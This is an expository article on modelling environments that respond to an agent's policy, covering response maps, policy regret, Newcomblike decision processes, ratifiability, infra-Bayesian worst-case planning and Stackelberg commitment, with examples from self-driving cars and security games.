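# Environment models for agents whose opponents adapt to their defences

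## Environments that react to the agent's defences

An environment model describes what follows from each of an agent's possible actions and how good or bad the result is. Many models in statistics and machine learning assume that the world does not adapt to the agent, so they fit badly where other people watch the agent and adjust. For example, thieves learn a guard's rounds, fraudsters learn which payments a filter stops, and drivers learn which cars always brake. Game theory, decision theory and online learning (the study of algorithms that make repeated decisions as data arrive) all offer ways to model such people.

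Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, illustrate the difficulty with a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. In their imagined experiment, the car chooses at random each day between careful and more aggressive driving. Other drivers do not know which it has chosen, so they behave the same around it either way. Careful driving presumably prevents enough accidents to outweigh the longer journeys, so it does better.

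Now suppose that a manufacturer puts many of these cars on the road, all of them careful. Other drivers know from reading about the cars or meeting a few that they rarely take risks. Some cut in front of them more often or refuse them right of way. Journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit is lost. The randomisation was sound, but it isolated the effect of the day's driving style by holding other drivers' behaviour constant, and that behaviour changes once the style becomes permanent and public.

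The agent is the party whose behaviour a designer chooses, here the car. Its policy is its full rule for acting, including the probabilities with which it randomises. The environment is everything else, including other people. The reward is a number that scores what happens, so that a quick arrival raises it and a collision lowers it. During the experiment, the car's policy was to choose between two driving styles by a daily coin toss, and after the launch it was to drive carefully every day. The car acts the same way on a careful day in the experiment as on a careful day after the launch, but it is following a different policy, and other drivers respond to the difference.

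### Four kinds of environment

In a fixed, random environment, the agent's actions have consequences but don't change the rule that links actions to consequences. For example, carrying an umbrella keeps the agent dry but doesn't change the probability of rain. The agent can learn this rule from enough past data.

The setter of a cryptic crossword tries to mislead every solver, and finished the puzzle before any of them picked up a pencil. Theorists call such an opponent an oblivious adversary: its moves may be hostile, but they do not depend on what the agent has done. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give the formal version. In each round t the adversary fixes a loss function f_t, and the adversary is oblivious if

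f_t(x_1, …, x_t) = f_t(x'_1, …, x'_{t−1}, x_t)

for all possible actions. In words, one could rewrite everything the agent did in earlier rounds and its loss in round t would stay the same. Past frequencies are a poor guide to such an opponent, who can change style whenever it likes. Online learning copes with this, because, as *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) points out, its guarantees do not require the data to come from any random process.

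An adaptive adversary reacts to past actions, so f_t in the notation above may now depend on the agent's whole history. For example, a tennis player who has just returned three serves from the left side of the court starts the next point a step further to the left.

An opponent can also react to the agent's policy itself, meaning the probabilities of its actions. For example, a commuter who knows that inspectors check one tram in twenty uses that figure to decide whether to buy a ticket, even if no inspector has ever checked her. She would change her behaviour on the day the tram company changed the rate, if she heard about it. Drivers who have read that a make of car drives timidly respond in the same way, even to the first one they meet.

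The term adaptive adversary covers both the tennis player and the commuter because the two kinds of opponent are similar. An opponent who has watched enough past actions can estimate the policy behind them, and one who knows how the agent learns can sometimes work out the policy exactly. Arora and colleagues give the example of EXP3, a popular learning algorithm that computes a probability for each of its options from what it has observed so far. An adversary who repeats the computation knows those probabilities before the algorithm draws its next action.

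### The response map and two values

Write π for the agent's policy. The response map R is a function that gives the opponent's behaviour, R(π), when the agent uses π and the opponent has had time to adjust. Write V(π, r) for the reward that policy π earns on average when the opponent behaves in way r. An agent that now uses π and thinks of switching to π' can then ask about two different numbers:

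- V(π', R(π)), the value of switching to π' while the opponent still responds to π;
- V(π', R(π')), the value of π' once the opponent has responded to the switch.

Some invented figures for the car show how V(π', R(π)) and V(π', R(π')) can differ. A careful trip scores 10 points and an aggressive trip scores 7, minus a point each time another driver cuts in. Drivers cut in four times per trip on a car that is always careful, twice on a car that is careful on half its days, and never on a car that is always aggressive. In the experiment, which uses the half-and-half policy π, careful days score 8 and aggressive days score 5, for an average of 6.5. If π' is "always careful", V(π', R(π)) is therefore 8, but V(π', R(π')) is only 6, because after the launch drivers learn that the car is always careful and cut in more often. A designer who switched to careful driving because of its three-point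 lead would lower the average score from 6.5 to 6. A car that everybody knew to be aggressive would score 7.

Suppose instead that drivers react half as strongly, with two cut-ins per trip on the always-careful car and one on the half-and-half car. Careful driving is then the right choice, scoring 8 after the response against 7 for aggressive driving. But the experiment would again have shown a three-point lead, 9 against 6. The lead is unchanged because careful and aggressive days alike ran under the same policy, and other drivers responded to that policy throughout. A longer experiment would estimate V(π', R(π)) more precisely but would not improve the estimate of V(π', R(π')). To measure the latter directly, the manufacturer would have to vary the policy where people can notice it, for instance by running careful cars in some cities and aggressive ones in others, and then wait for drivers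 to adapt.

Online learning is one of two research fields that have arrived at the quantities V(π', R(π)) and V(π', R(π')). It usually judges an algorithm by its regret, which is the algorithm's loss minus the loss of the best fixed alternative. Arora and colleagues object that the standard definition computes the alternative's loss as if the adversary kept reacting to the original actions while the player "somehow manages to secretly play" something else. Standard regret therefore uses V(π', R(π)), and they propose replacing it with policy regret, which uses V(π', R(π')), where the adversary reacts to the alternative.

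The other field is the study of predictions that change what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a predictive model with parameters θ, so D corresponds to R. They define a "decoupled performative risk", the expected loss of model θ' on the data that result from deploying θ, and a "performative risk", the expected loss of a model on the data that result from its own deployment. These are the two values above with the sign reversed, because they measure losses and V measures gains. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) concludes that learning in such a setting needs "some form of counterfactual extrapolation", meaning a guess about how the data would change under a rule not yet deployed. It acknowledges that a designer can skip the guess when the rule's effect on the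 data is small enough.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model always produces the same data, whenever it is deployed. The response map R makes the same idealising assumption about people, so it leaves out the weeks when drivers are still learning what the new cars do, and any grudges or habits left over from the old ones.

### How drivers respond to cautious cars

The story about the car was a thought experiment, but there is now some evidence on how real drivers behave. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars on public roads for moments when a human driver cut into the lane ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 ahead of nearby human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of the human drivers,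 and a similar difference remained when they compared only cut-ins at similar speeds.

That fits the story, but other explanations fit the figures too. Alhuraish and colleagues could not observe what drivers intended. Some may have exploited a car that they expected to give way, while others may have judged, correctly, that a car which brakes so reliably is safer to pull in front of. The Waymo also keeps a longer distance to the vehicle ahead, which by itself changes the gaps available to other drivers. And gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous ones, made up a smaller share of cut-ins ahead of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), which would be surprising if drivers were exploiting it without restraint.

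A small field test gives more direct evidence about the cause. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, report that drivers accepted smaller gaps when they met a car they could recognise as automated, and pulled in closer ahead of it after overtaking. The experiment of Bell and colleagues removes this recognition, since its drivers cannot tell a careful day from an aggressive one. But only 18 people took part in the field test, which was run in a controlled setting in the Netherlands, and the automated car was a "Wizard of Oz" car, one that only appears to drive itself.

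Engineers have also begun to estimate response maps from data. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 50 drivers who met simulated self-driving cars at a crossroads in virtual reality. One type of car always yielded, one never did, and one imitated how human drivers decide whether to yield. For each combination of car type and crossing layout with enough data, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the driver's acceleration or braking from both cars' movements over the preceding few seconds. The formulas differed by car type. For example, at a crossing where nobody had a clear right of way, drivers facing the yielding car accelerated earlier than drivers facing either of the others.

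This amounts to an estimate of R at three policies, with no value for a fourth. The comparison between types also rests on reading the fitted maps for a few selected crossings. Because the formulas take recent movements as input, they mostly capture how drivers react to the car in front of them, and little of how they react to its reputation.

This does not imply that caution is a mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) cites Waymo's estimate that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities. The figure comes from public roads, where other drivers have had some time to learn the cars' habits, so it is an estimate of the V(π, R(π)) kind and includes whatever response there has been so far. It leaves out travel time, which is the other half of the reward in the example. Because it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers,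 it also does not show how a more assertive Waymo would have done.

### A guard, a thief and two doors

Game theory supplies most of the vocabulary for opponents who respond deliberately. For example, suppose a building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one door a night. Silver worth 3 is behind one door, and tools worth 1 are behind the other. Each night a thief tries one door, steals what is behind it if the guard is at the other door, and otherwise gets nothing.

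A best response is the action that gives an actor the best outcome, given what the other is doing. If the guard always watches the silver, the thief's best response is to take the tools, and the guard loses 1 a night. If the guard moved to the tool door, the thief would take the silver instead, and the guard would lose 3 a night. V(π', R(π')) is the value of moving once the thief has responded this way. After a month of watching the silver, though, the guard's logbook shows thefts only at the tool door. An estimate based on it would be V(π', R(π)), which assumes the thief would keep taking the tools and so predicts that moving would end the losses.

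The guard does better with a mixed strategy, one that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the guard watches the silver with probability p, the thief expects 3(1 − p) from the silver door and p from the tool door. At p = 3/4, both doors yield 3/4 of a unit on average. At any other p, one of the doors yields more than that.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The guard's three-quarters policy is a maximin strategy, meaning it makes the worst outcome an opponent could inflict as good as possible. It limits the guard's expected loss to at most 3/4, even if the thief learns the probabilities, compared with at most 1 for a guard who never leaves the silver.

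A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The guard has no reason to shift only if the thief tries the silver door a quarter of the time and the tool door three-quarters of the time, so the thief tries the more valuable door less often. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, equilibrium strategies and maximin strategies are the same. In other games they can differ, and the outcome can also depend on who moves first, which the Stackelberg equilibrium takes into account.

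When the guard watches the silver exactly three-quarters of the time, either door is a best response for the thief, so R(π) is not a single behaviour unless the model includes a rule for how the thief breaks ties.

### Responders who are neither rational nor hostile

R need not be a best response. Bell and colleagues built their formal model, the Newcomblike decision process, so that the environment can depend on the agent's policy in any way. They did this because most people probably do not reason rationally about rare disasters such as car crashes, and they use a simplified picture of how an automated car behaves even when a detailed one is available. Broaddus and colleagues likewise fit drivers' behaviour without assuming it is optimal.

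The responder also doesn't have to wish the agent harm. A British survey participant quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Human drivers will probably bully self-driving cars* said of such cars: "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round." He wants to get home sooner. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who attacked a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026. He punched at its windows for about six minutes and shouted at the three passengers for giving money to a robot, and the car drove off only when he had stepped far enough away. Both responses depend on the car's policy of not driving at someone in its way. A change that deters the impatient driver, such as edging forward, could be dangerous with the attacker. "Opponent" therefore means an outside actor who has its own aims and responds to the agent's policy, whether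 or not those aims include hurting the agent.

Here, "reflexive" describes an environment containing actors who form expectations about what the agent will do and act on them. An environment can depend on the agent's policy without being reflexive. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The outcome depends on the bank's policy, and the two values differ, but the borrower may never have thought about the bank's model. The commuter on the tram, however, responds according to her beliefs about the inspectors. Predicting her response therefore requires asking what she can see of the policy, how she reasons from it, what she remembers, and whether she would gain by misleading the people who set it.

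## Models in which outcomes depend on the agent's policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and two rules. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The reward rule scores each step, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

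A Markov decision process can include drivers who react when a car brakes. It can't naturally represent drivers who react to the car's reputation, because a car that always brakes and a car that brakes one time in ten get the same response whenever they both brake. Bell and colleagues therefore define a Newcomblike decision process, in which the transition and reward rules also take the agent's policy as an input.

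The two rules must also cover actions that the policy never takes. If a car is known for careful driving, the model must specify what would happen if it drove aggressively just once, while everyone still expected care. Let q_π(a) be the value of taking action a while others still respond to π, which is V(a, R(π)) in the notation of response maps. The policy itself earns V(π, R(π)). In a problem with a single state, this is the average of the values q_π(a), weighted by how often π takes each action.

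Bell and colleagues mostly assume that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in outcomes. They argue that even an opponent who has the agent's source code may be unable to read exact probabilities from it, and would have to estimate them by running the code many times. Such estimates shift gradually as the policy shifts. An optimal policy always exists under this assumption, but may not exist without it. For example, if passengers bought tickets whenever the chance of an inspection was above zero, the tram company would want the lowest inspection rate above zero, and there is no such number.

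Some Newcomblike decision processes are not games, because the environment's response to the policy need not be anybody's best response. It could come from drivers who treat all cautious cars alike, or from a predictor with no stake in the outcome. Bell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this freedom. Game theorists can predict and advise several players at once because they assume that everybody is rational, whereas someone using Bell and colleagues' model can advise only one agent and has to specify how everyone else responds.

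### Newcomb's problem

The model takes its name from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. But if the predictor expected the agent to take both, the opaque box is empty.

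Bell and colleagues use smaller numbers. Action 1 takes the opaque box, which holds 10 if the predictor expected action 1 and nothing otherwise. Action 2 takes both boxes and so adds the 5 in the transparent one. The policy takes action 1 with probability p, and the predictor, who knows the policy, expects action 1 with the same probability p. On average:

- action 1 pays 10p;
- action 2 pays 5 + 10p;
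- the policy earns p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| p | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Action 2 is better by 5 in every row, but the best policy never takes it. Both are true because comparing the two actions holds p fixed, while comparing two policies changes p. The same applies to the self-driving car, where careful driving corresponds to action 2.

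Philosophers usually imagine a predictor who guesses the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and an agent who cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version, since the outcome then depends only on the action. Bell and colleagues think their version fits AI systems better, because anyone who has a program's code can predict how often it makes each choice, even when nobody can predict the individual choices.

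### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper's problem from the 1970s shows why an agent may need to randomise. An agent in Damascus can stay or flee to Aleppo before Death comes tomorrow. Death has already chosen which city to visit by predicting the agent's policy, and the agent dies if it is in that city. The agent scores 10 for surviving and 0 for dying.

If the agent stays with probability p, Death goes to Damascus with probability p. Staying then pays 10(1 − p) and fleeing pays 10p, so the policy earns

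p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

This is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and reaches its maximum of 5 at p = 1/2. An agent who always stays, or always flees, is certain to die. A Markov decision process has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but here the only optimal policy is to choose each action with probability 1/2.

In both problems the predictor in effect draws from the same probabilities as the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) formalises this dependence by including "dependants" in the environment, each with a policy that is a function of the agent's, π_j = F_j(π_0). (CDT is causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes and so recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes.) For the predictor and for Death, F_j copies π_0. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) allow a broader dependence in *Extending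 Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, where environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They propose measuring an agent's capacity for self-reflection by its average performance across many such environments.

### Ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available while the environment responds to that policy. In symbols, if π(a) > 0, then q_π(a) ≥ q_π(b) for every action b. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, because any policy that sometimes takes one box is then choosing an action worth 5 less than taking both. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy stays or flees with equal probability, so that both actions have a value of 5.

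The term comes from ratificationism, a doctrine in philosophical decision theory. Very roughly, it holds that a rational decision must lead to acts that still look best once the agent takes the decision into account. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. Philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who insists on ratifiability gives up half the available reward.

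Bell and colleagues also define a weaker condition. A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have equal value, whatever the value of the actions it never takes. Every policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including the policy of taking one box.

An optimal policy can fail even the weak test. In one of their examples, the environment penalises departures from an even mixture by subtracting 100(p − 1/2)² from the reward for either action, where p is the probability of action 1. Before the penalty, the reward for action 1 is 1 higher than for action 2. The best policy is p = 0.505, with an expected reward of about 0.5. But action 1 is better by 1 whatever the policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which gives a reward of 1 − 25 = −24. Increasing the penalty would widen the gap without limit.

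A problem can also have several ratifiable policies of different quality. Suppose an agent and a partner who follows the same policy each choose between a and b. They score 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both strongly ratifiable. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is also strongly ratifiable, because both actions then have an expected score of 2/3, but it has the lowest expected score of any policy.

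Ratifiability is more reassuring against an enemy. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and best-responds, only a maximin strategy can be ratifiable. For the guard with two doors, that strategy is to watch the silver three-quarters of the time, and it is ratifiable only if the thief mixes between the doors as in the Nash equilibrium.

### What a value-based learner settles on

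Ratifiability matters to engineers because of how common learning algorithms work. A value-based learner chooses actions using a Q-function, a table or neural network that estimates the future reward from each action in each state. After taking an action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another one. A softmax learner takes every action with some probability, favouring those with higher estimates, and a "temperature" controls how strongly. Designers usually lower ε or the temperature over time, so that the learner ends up taking almost only the actions it rates highest.

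Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy is strongly ratifiable. They assume that the learner becomes greedy in the long run and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. The second condition holds for standard algorithms when they keep exploring and use suitable learning rates. Suppose that the learner settled on a policy that is not strongly ratifiable, meaning that it sometimes takes an action worth less, under that policy, than some alternative. Its estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and it would then almost entirely stop taking the worse action, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on that policy.

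Newcomb's problem shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a learner starts at p = 0.95. Taking one box pays 9.5 on average and taking both pays 14.5, so the learner shifts towards taking both. At p = 0.5 the figures are 5 and 10, and it shifts further. When p is near zero, the policy earns about 5, down from nearly 10, but taking both boxes still looks better by 5. The estimates of q_π(a) are roughly right at each step, but the Q-function has no entry for what a different policy would earn, so the learner never compares the 5 it gets now with the 10 it could have.

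A learner that stops exploring might avoid this outcome. If it tries each alternative only finitely many times, its estimates for those actions can stay wrong forever, and Bell and colleagues can then prove only that its final policy is weakly ratifiable. Such a learner could settle on taking one box, but only by luck, and the same lack of exploration could leave it with a bad policy in an ordinary environment.

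### Learners that never settle

Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is the even mixture, and an ε-greedy learner can't settle on it because it always favours one action. While it mostly stays in Damascus, its rare trips to Aleppo go well, so it switches to Aleppo, and later switches back for the same reason. Even if it spent half the days of a year in each city, it would earn close to nothing, because Death responds to each day's policy, which is nearly certain to pick one particular city.

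Softmax learners can choose between actions with equal probability, and they often do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which being caught in Aleppo scores 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each of many cooling schedules. The learner reliably reached this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, and the success rate changed sharply around the schedule in which the temperature falls as one over the square root of the number of steps.

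Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that slow cooling does not guarantee convergence. It has three actions in a cycle, and each action gives a higher reward when the policy often takes the next one in the cycle. If all three actions are fairly common, each also gives a bonus that grows with its own probability. The even mixture is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Close to it, any action that becomes slightly more likely also becomes more rewarding, so the learner moves away from the mixture. Far from it, the bonus disappears, and there is no other ratifiable policy to settle on. Bell and colleagues prove that a broad class of softmax learners almost surely never converges in this problem, and their plot of the learner's expected movements shows arrows leading away from the even mixture.

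The Repellor Problem is artificial, but a fairly simple game seems to cause the same trouble. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching its favourite move, and the stretches between switches grew longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that in this game even the long-run share of each move never settles, though they have not proved it.

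Bell and colleagues nevertheless expect practical algorithms for such environments to build on value-based learning. First, most real environments depend on the policy only in part; nearly everything around a self-driving car responds to the car's actions rather than its policy. Second, value-based methods are mature, whereas a learner for Newcomblike processes in general would have to be developed from scratch. Third, value-based learners sometimes find the optimal policy anyway, as some do in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. Bell and colleagues therefore propose extending these learners to detect and correct their failures. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because even a policy-dependent response in a small part of the environment can reverse a decision if the options are otherwise nearly equal in value.

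A more direct remedy is to learn the value of whole policies. A learner that tried p = 0 and p = 1 in Newcomb's problem and recorded payoffs of 5 and 10 would choose p = 1. Bell and colleagues mention this approach and doubt only whether it is practical. There are far more policies than actions, and against human opponents each trial must last until people notice the new policy and adjust.

### Planning for the worst case

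An agent could instead reason about how others will respond before it has tried anything. In the usual approach, which is Bayesian, the agent lists possible environments, gives each a probability and revises the probabilities as it observes more. This works well when the true environment is on the list. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* why it may not be. A real agent is part of the world and smaller than it, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the world. The world may also contain copies of the agent or reliable predictions of its behaviour. This makes it hard to list an environment containing an opponent who is as complicated as the agent and who models the agent in turn.

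Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel set out in a series of posts, is a theory designed for this situation (Filan 2021, an interview with Kosoy). The theory separates ordinary uncertainty, for which the agent has probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, for which it has no basis for choosing any. A hypothesis is a set of possible environments with no probabilities attached to its members. The agent rates each policy by the lowest expected reward it would earn in any of these environments and picks the policy with the highest rating, so it plans as if an adversary chose the environment.

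Newcomb's problem fits this scheme through a device known as the Nirvana trick. The set contains one environment for each policy that the predictor might expect. Whenever the agent acts contrary to the expectation, the model awards it an infinite reward. With the payoffs above, and considering only the two policies that never randomise, this gives:

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
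|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Agent takes both | infinite | 5 | 5 |

The adversary wants the agent to do badly, so it never chooses an environment in which the prediction is wrong, because the agent would then receive infinite reward. In the remaining environments the prediction matches the policy, so the agent takes one box. The infinite reward, which the agent never receives, serves only to make the minimum equal V(π, R(π)).

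The trick works only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a wrong prediction. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that a perfect predictor fills the large one only if the agent would take it alone when it sees that it is full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the large box is empty, so the agent never sees it full and cannot contradict the prediction. The adversary can therefore choose this environment against any policy, and the agent gains nothing by being disposed to take one box. If the predictor occasionally fills the box by mistake, the agent can contradict the prediction and the trick works again. Ordinary opponents can hold uncorrected beliefs in the same way. For example, a burglar who wrongly believes that a house has a dog stays away and does not find out.

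The theory also needs its own learning rule, because ordinary Bayesian updating discards whatever an observation rules out. An agent that plans for the worst case could then change its mind about which environment is worst and abandon the plan it first rated best. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by giving each probability distribution μ a weight λ and an offset b, so that a reward function f has the value λE_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out some histories, the rule adds their expected reward to b. The agent therefore still counts what it would have earned in those histories, and its later choices agree with its original plan.

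### The 2026 implementation

In the workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Their agent computes the worst-case value of each policy in a list of candidates, picks the policy with the highest, draws an action from it and updates its beliefs. The agent handles only stateless problems, in which one round has no effect on the next.

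One test was a version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if a predictor of accuracy α expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. At α = 1 the predictor expects one-boxing as often as the agent does it, and at α = 0.5 it guesses at random. Raising the probability of one-boxing by δ increases the expected contents of the opaque box by $10(2α − 1)δ and reduces the expected money from the transparent box by $δ. One-boxing is therefore better when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent correctly took one box above this threshold and both boxes below it.

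The result is limited because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. As they acknowledge, it had nothing to learn. It also had no unknowns to be pessimistic about. Any planner that computed V(π, R(π)) for each candidate policy from the same information would have made the same choices. The test confirms that an agent that evaluates whole policies avoids the trap that catches value-based learners, provided it is given the response map.

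Worst-case planning makes a difference in the other experiments. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change at every step for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per pull than it would have with the other arm, compared with 0.5 less for an agent that always pulls the first. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. Their infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling that arm even if the first one paid more for a long time. They defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive.

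Another experiment adds a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a "risky" world the better arm occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats whether the world is safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty, so it assigns no probability to either. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that assign a prior probability to the risky world and pick the action with the highest expected reward.

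| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Pulling the worse arm 99 times in a safe world would produce the same regret, so the agent almost never pulled the better one.

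In none of these experiments does the agent learn about outcomes that depend on its policy. The agent already knew everything in Newcomb's problem, and in the trap experiment it learned, but the slot machine's outcomes did not depend on its policy. Learning how an unfamiliar opponent responds, the task a defender usually faces, therefore remains untested. Aryal and colleagues also list the restriction to small sets of hypotheses as a limitation, and note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

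### Is worst-case planning too pessimistic?

A common objection to infra-Bayesianism is that the worst case is often absurd. Anyone might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but people should not base their plans on that possibility. An agent that assumed the worst about everything it did not fully understand could spend most of its effort guarding against opponents that do not exist.

Defenders of the theory reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It assigns ordinary probabilities to many hypotheses, and one of these can be that strokes are rare. As evidence for that hypothesis accumulates, the agent plans accordingly. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does has no effect on its choice of policy, because every policy gets the same score.

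The reply answers the objection about strokes, but the designer must still decide which uncertainties get probabilities and which get the worst case. That decision can matter a lot. In the trap experiment, the agent lost heavily in safe worlds because it treated the choice between safe and risky as Knightian. With opponents, the decision depends on what they want. The thief gains exactly what the guard loses, so a guard who plans for the worst is planning for what a well-informed thief would do. An impatient driver only wants to get home, so a car that expected him to do whatever would harm it most would predict his behaviour wrongly.

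## Committing to a defence that the opponent will observe

An agent that knows what its opponent wants can predict R(π) instead of assuming the worst. The agent works out the opponent's best response to each policy the agent might use, then picks the policy with the highest V(π, R(π)). Game theorists call this the Stackelberg model, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that chooses how much to produce before its competitor does.

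The agent is the leader and moves first, committing to a policy that it cannot later change. This policy may be a mixed strategy. The opponent is the follower, who observes the policy and plays a best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the policy that is best for it, given how the follower will respond.

### The value of commitment

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) uses a small game to show what the leader can gain. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff, and the second is the follower's.

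| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both players move at the same time. Row a gives the leader 1 more than row b in either column, so b is a dominated action and the leader plays a. A follower who works this out plays c, which gives him 1 instead of 0. The pair (a, c) is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 1.

Suppose the leader can commit to b. The follower would get 0 from c and 1 from d, so he plays d, and the leader gets 2. Playing b still gives the leader one point less than a in either column, but it also moves the follower from c to d, which gives the leader two points more in either row. Row b is dominated when the rows are compared with the follower's behaviour held fixed, as in V(π', R(π)). A leader who can commit should instead compare values of V(π', R(π')).

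The leader can do better still by committing to an even mixture of a and b. The follower then gets 1/2 from either column. If he plays d, the leader gets 3 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 2.5. The leader needs to play b only often enough to keep the follower willing to play d, and playing it more often lowers the leader's average payoff.

Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that merely announcing b would not work, because the leader could still gain a point by switching to a at the last moment. The follower would expect the switch and play c. In the language of Newcomblike decision processes, playing b is not strongly ratifiable, so the leader needs something that stops it from switching.

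The follower must also learn the leader's probabilities but not which row was drawn. If the leader tossed a coin and showed the follower the chosen row, the follower would answer a with c and b with d. The leader would then get 1 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 1.5 instead of 2.5.

Committing to a single action, such as rock in rock-paper-scissors, can be a bad idea. But a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy can always choose its equilibrium strategy, so it never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, provided that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. In a two-player zero-sum game, it never does better either. The leader's best commitment is then a maximin strategy, which gives the same expected payoff whether or not the opponent sees it in advance.

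### Breaking ties

The leader gets 2.5 in the example only if the indifferent follower chooses d. If he chose c, the leader would get 0.5. Most work on these games uses the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a follower with several best responses picks the one that is best for the leader. A weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that he picks the one that is worst for the leader.

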